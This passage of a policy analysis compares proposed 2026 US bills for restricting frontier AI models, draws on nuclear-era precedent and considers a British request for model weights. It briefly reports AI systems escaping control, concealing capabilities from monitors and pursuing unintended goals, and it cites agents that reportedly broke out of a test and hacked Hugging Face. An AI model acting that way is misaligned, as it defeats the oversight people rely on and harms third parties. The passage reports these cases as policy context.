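Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The same day, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a separate bill. They had not published its text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on its terms.

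| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a restriction | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting an Under Secretary for AI Security | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The government, with the extent of its power still under discussion |
| On what finding | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model is unsafe |
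| For how long | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit | Not reported |
| Who must be told | Four congressional committees within 3 days; the public, for final orders | Congress, with no deadline; users, where practicable | Not reported |
| Who can reverse it | The Secretary; a federal court in Washington, for final orders | The Secretary; a federal appeals court in Washington | A federal court |

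The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. A risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

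Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a company on day 0. The company has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but may choose the hearing officer. The provisional order lapses by day 45. To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as the facts justify a new finding.

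Under the bill, a court could review a final order but not a provisional one, unless the company argued that the law was unconstitutional. A company could therefore wait 45 days before a judge considered its case. Lutnick's controls on Fable 5 ended well before that, so Anthropic might never have reached a court under this bill either. But the bill would have required Lutnick to send Congress his reasons within three days, and to offer Anthropic a chance to fix the problem.

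The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, but another AI model does not count as "elsewhere". That would weaken one of Anthropic's main defences in June, which was that less capable models could find the same flaws. (The company could still argue that help from a rival's public model is already "publicly available", a phrase in another part of the definition.)

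The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is valuable because officials could otherwise bypass the Act's safeguards. But it applies only to that ground. Lutnick's stated reason in June was that foreign military intelligence might use the models, and a future Secretary could send another export letter citing the same reason.

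The bill's expert office is also weak. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that a single line among the definitions creates the Under Secretary, who would have to write most of the rules. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could ignore their advice on emergency orders. The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would give Commerce a source of warnings other than a company's competitors.

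The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large companies that offer hosted models to be able to shut them down or cut off particular users. The Secretary could order a company to act only after an incident. Incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a model concealing a capability from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results.

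The Secretary would therefore have to wait for an incident, though a minor one could be enough. Lutnick's concern in June would probably not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers had found a weakness but nobody had reported an incident. Lieu has cited attacks by rogue agents as the reason to hurry. But the bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might cover the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test that summer and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A government lawyer would answer that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once the agents have left it, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

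A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to go to court. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill's worst fault seems to be that orders have no end date, so unless a court intervened, an official could keep a model offline indefinitely by doing nothing.

Anthropic has privately circulated a bill that would require the Commerce Department to go to court before stopping a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk on much the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other agency could suspend a model. The process need not be slow, because judges can act within hours in urgent cases. But Anthropic has an obvious interest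 in making models hard to suspend, and a judge who has to rule in an evening will depend heavily on whichever side explains the technology better.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the Senate talks had reached a standstill. Obernolte had hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan has since revised the bill without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, while the original would also have overridden stronger ones.

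The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone votes, they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Wiblin expects them to struggle to override a veto of a strong AI bill, and suggests attaching popular measures to laws that Congress has to pass.

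The theory of delegation described earlier predicts that a Democratic Congress will be reluctant to give discretion to a Republican president, yet the FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR bills all rely on his Commerce Department. If Democrats wait for a president they trust, the executive will keep its current methods, which don't require a finding, a deadline or a report to Congress.

Congress also has to decide which of its members will do the work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Every bill mainly about atomic energy used to go to the Joint Committee. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Senate Democrats' leadership election to Chuck Schumer on December 1. In the House, some incoming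 committee leaders are lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Their motive is selfish, but they may be right to oppose it, because a single expert committee can become as fond of its subject as the Joint Committee did.

### How far the nuclear record transfers

The largest difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 the government owned most of what it wanted to keep secret, but private companies own the leading AI models and can go to court to defend them. Restricting a model can also interrupt the work of hundreds of millions of users at once.

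Drawing a line is also much harder for AI models than for nuclear weapons, because models improve by degrees. Whether a country has exploded a nuclear weapon is a yes-or-no question, and in 1958 Congress could write a "substantial progress" test that only one ally plainly passed. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods produced dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

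Nuclear secrets also kept their value for decades, partly because no rival government published its bomb designs. Closed AI models lead open-weight ones in hacking ability by a few months, and a review as long as the 90 days Congress gets for a civil nuclear agreement would use up much of that lead. The isotope exports of the late 1940s are a better comparison for model weights than the bomb is, because other countries could soon supply isotopes too.

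Nuclear weapons and AI are more alike in how people have responded to them. In both cases, officials have kept their rules secret for longer than they needed to, and allies who were shut out have tried to build the technology themselves. Most of the people best able to judge the danger have also made their careers in the field. The AEC took its scientific advice from men who had built the bomb. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, but many people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at an AI company. Model weights also resemble weapon designs in that copies can't be recalled.

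Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as an approach to AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments cannot enforce limits on who has powerful models, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think such limits would leave society dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. They would rather strengthen the defences of potential targets of attacks.

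Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend a version of the analogy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), comparing advanced AI chips to fissile material because chips are physical objects that a few companies make and governments can count. The comparison works well for training but less well for weights that already exist, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Chip controls also depend on officials who want to enforce them. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

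Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that secrecy cannot be the main protection for long. But their own remedy, repairing software, takes time, and a few months' head start would help hospitals and power companies do it. The nuclear record is a poor guide to how long the United States can keep weights to itself, though it is more useful for predicting how officials will behave while they try.

### An ally asks for a copy

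Britain could sensibly ask an American company for the weights of its best model, to run in a government data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's models in June while testing them, and British officials would not want to send their secrets to a foreign company's servers. If the company hosted the model instead, it could cut off Britain's access at any time.

**If developers decide,** the company's board can say yes or no. Commerce deleted its control on model weights in November 2026, so the company could probably send the weights to Britain without a licence unless Commerce first sent it an is-informed letter. A private board could then give a foreign government a permanent copy without any official's consent. Most boards would refuse, because one careless employee in the British data centre could lose them their most valuable asset. They would instead sell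 Britain hosted access, as they already do.

**If the executive decides,** Britain could get a quick answer, which would matter if it were under attack. But a power to stop models is nearly useless once the weights are abroad. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could not block the transfer, because no incident would have occurred yet. After an incident, the Secretary could order the company to shut down its own model, but the copy in Britain would keep running. If Britain instead used the model on the company's servers, the same order would end its access within minutes.

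**If an expert agency decides,** it can assess how well Britain guards the building that holds the weights, who can enter it, and whether anyone there could remove the model's safeguards. The AEC had to make similar judgments about foreign security under the 1951 amendment. If the agency published its standards, Japan or France would also know how to qualify. However, the agency could not easily weigh the diplomatic damage of refusing one ally after accepting another, so the State Department would need a say. For hosted access, the agency could review the company's safeguards once instead of inspecting every customer's premises.

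**If Congress authorises temporary restrictions,** they would do little to help with this request, as the FRONTIER Act shows. The Secretary could aim an order at one recipient or one channel of access, but would first have to determine that a British data centre presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would treat the transfer as a deployment, so the company would probably have to publish a report on the model's risks, but nobody in government would have to approve the transfer.

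The United States should handle Britain's request through something more like the 1958 agreement. Congress could review one agreement covering several generations of models, with conditions on security and on passing the weights to anyone else. Officials would then decide on each model within those terms. Copying the "substantial progress" test would not make sense, because an ally that had already built a frontier model would have little need for an American one.

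Giving Britain the weights would be less dangerous than giving it the design for a new kind of bomb, if open-weight models keep improving at their present pace. Someone who stole the British copy would have a better model than anyone could download for perhaps half a year, whereas a warhead design from 1958 still works. The United States would also keep some influence, since Britain would soon want the next model. But this reasoning fails if a model could do serious enough harm within that half-year.

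Britain might settle for less than a copy of the weights. If its main fear is another sudden shutdown, the United States could promise in writing to give notice before cutting off hosted access, and to keep a few essential users connected while the two governments talked. The United States would give up little, and the weights would stay where they are. But British officials who want to use the model on their own secrets would still need computers whose data no foreign company can see.
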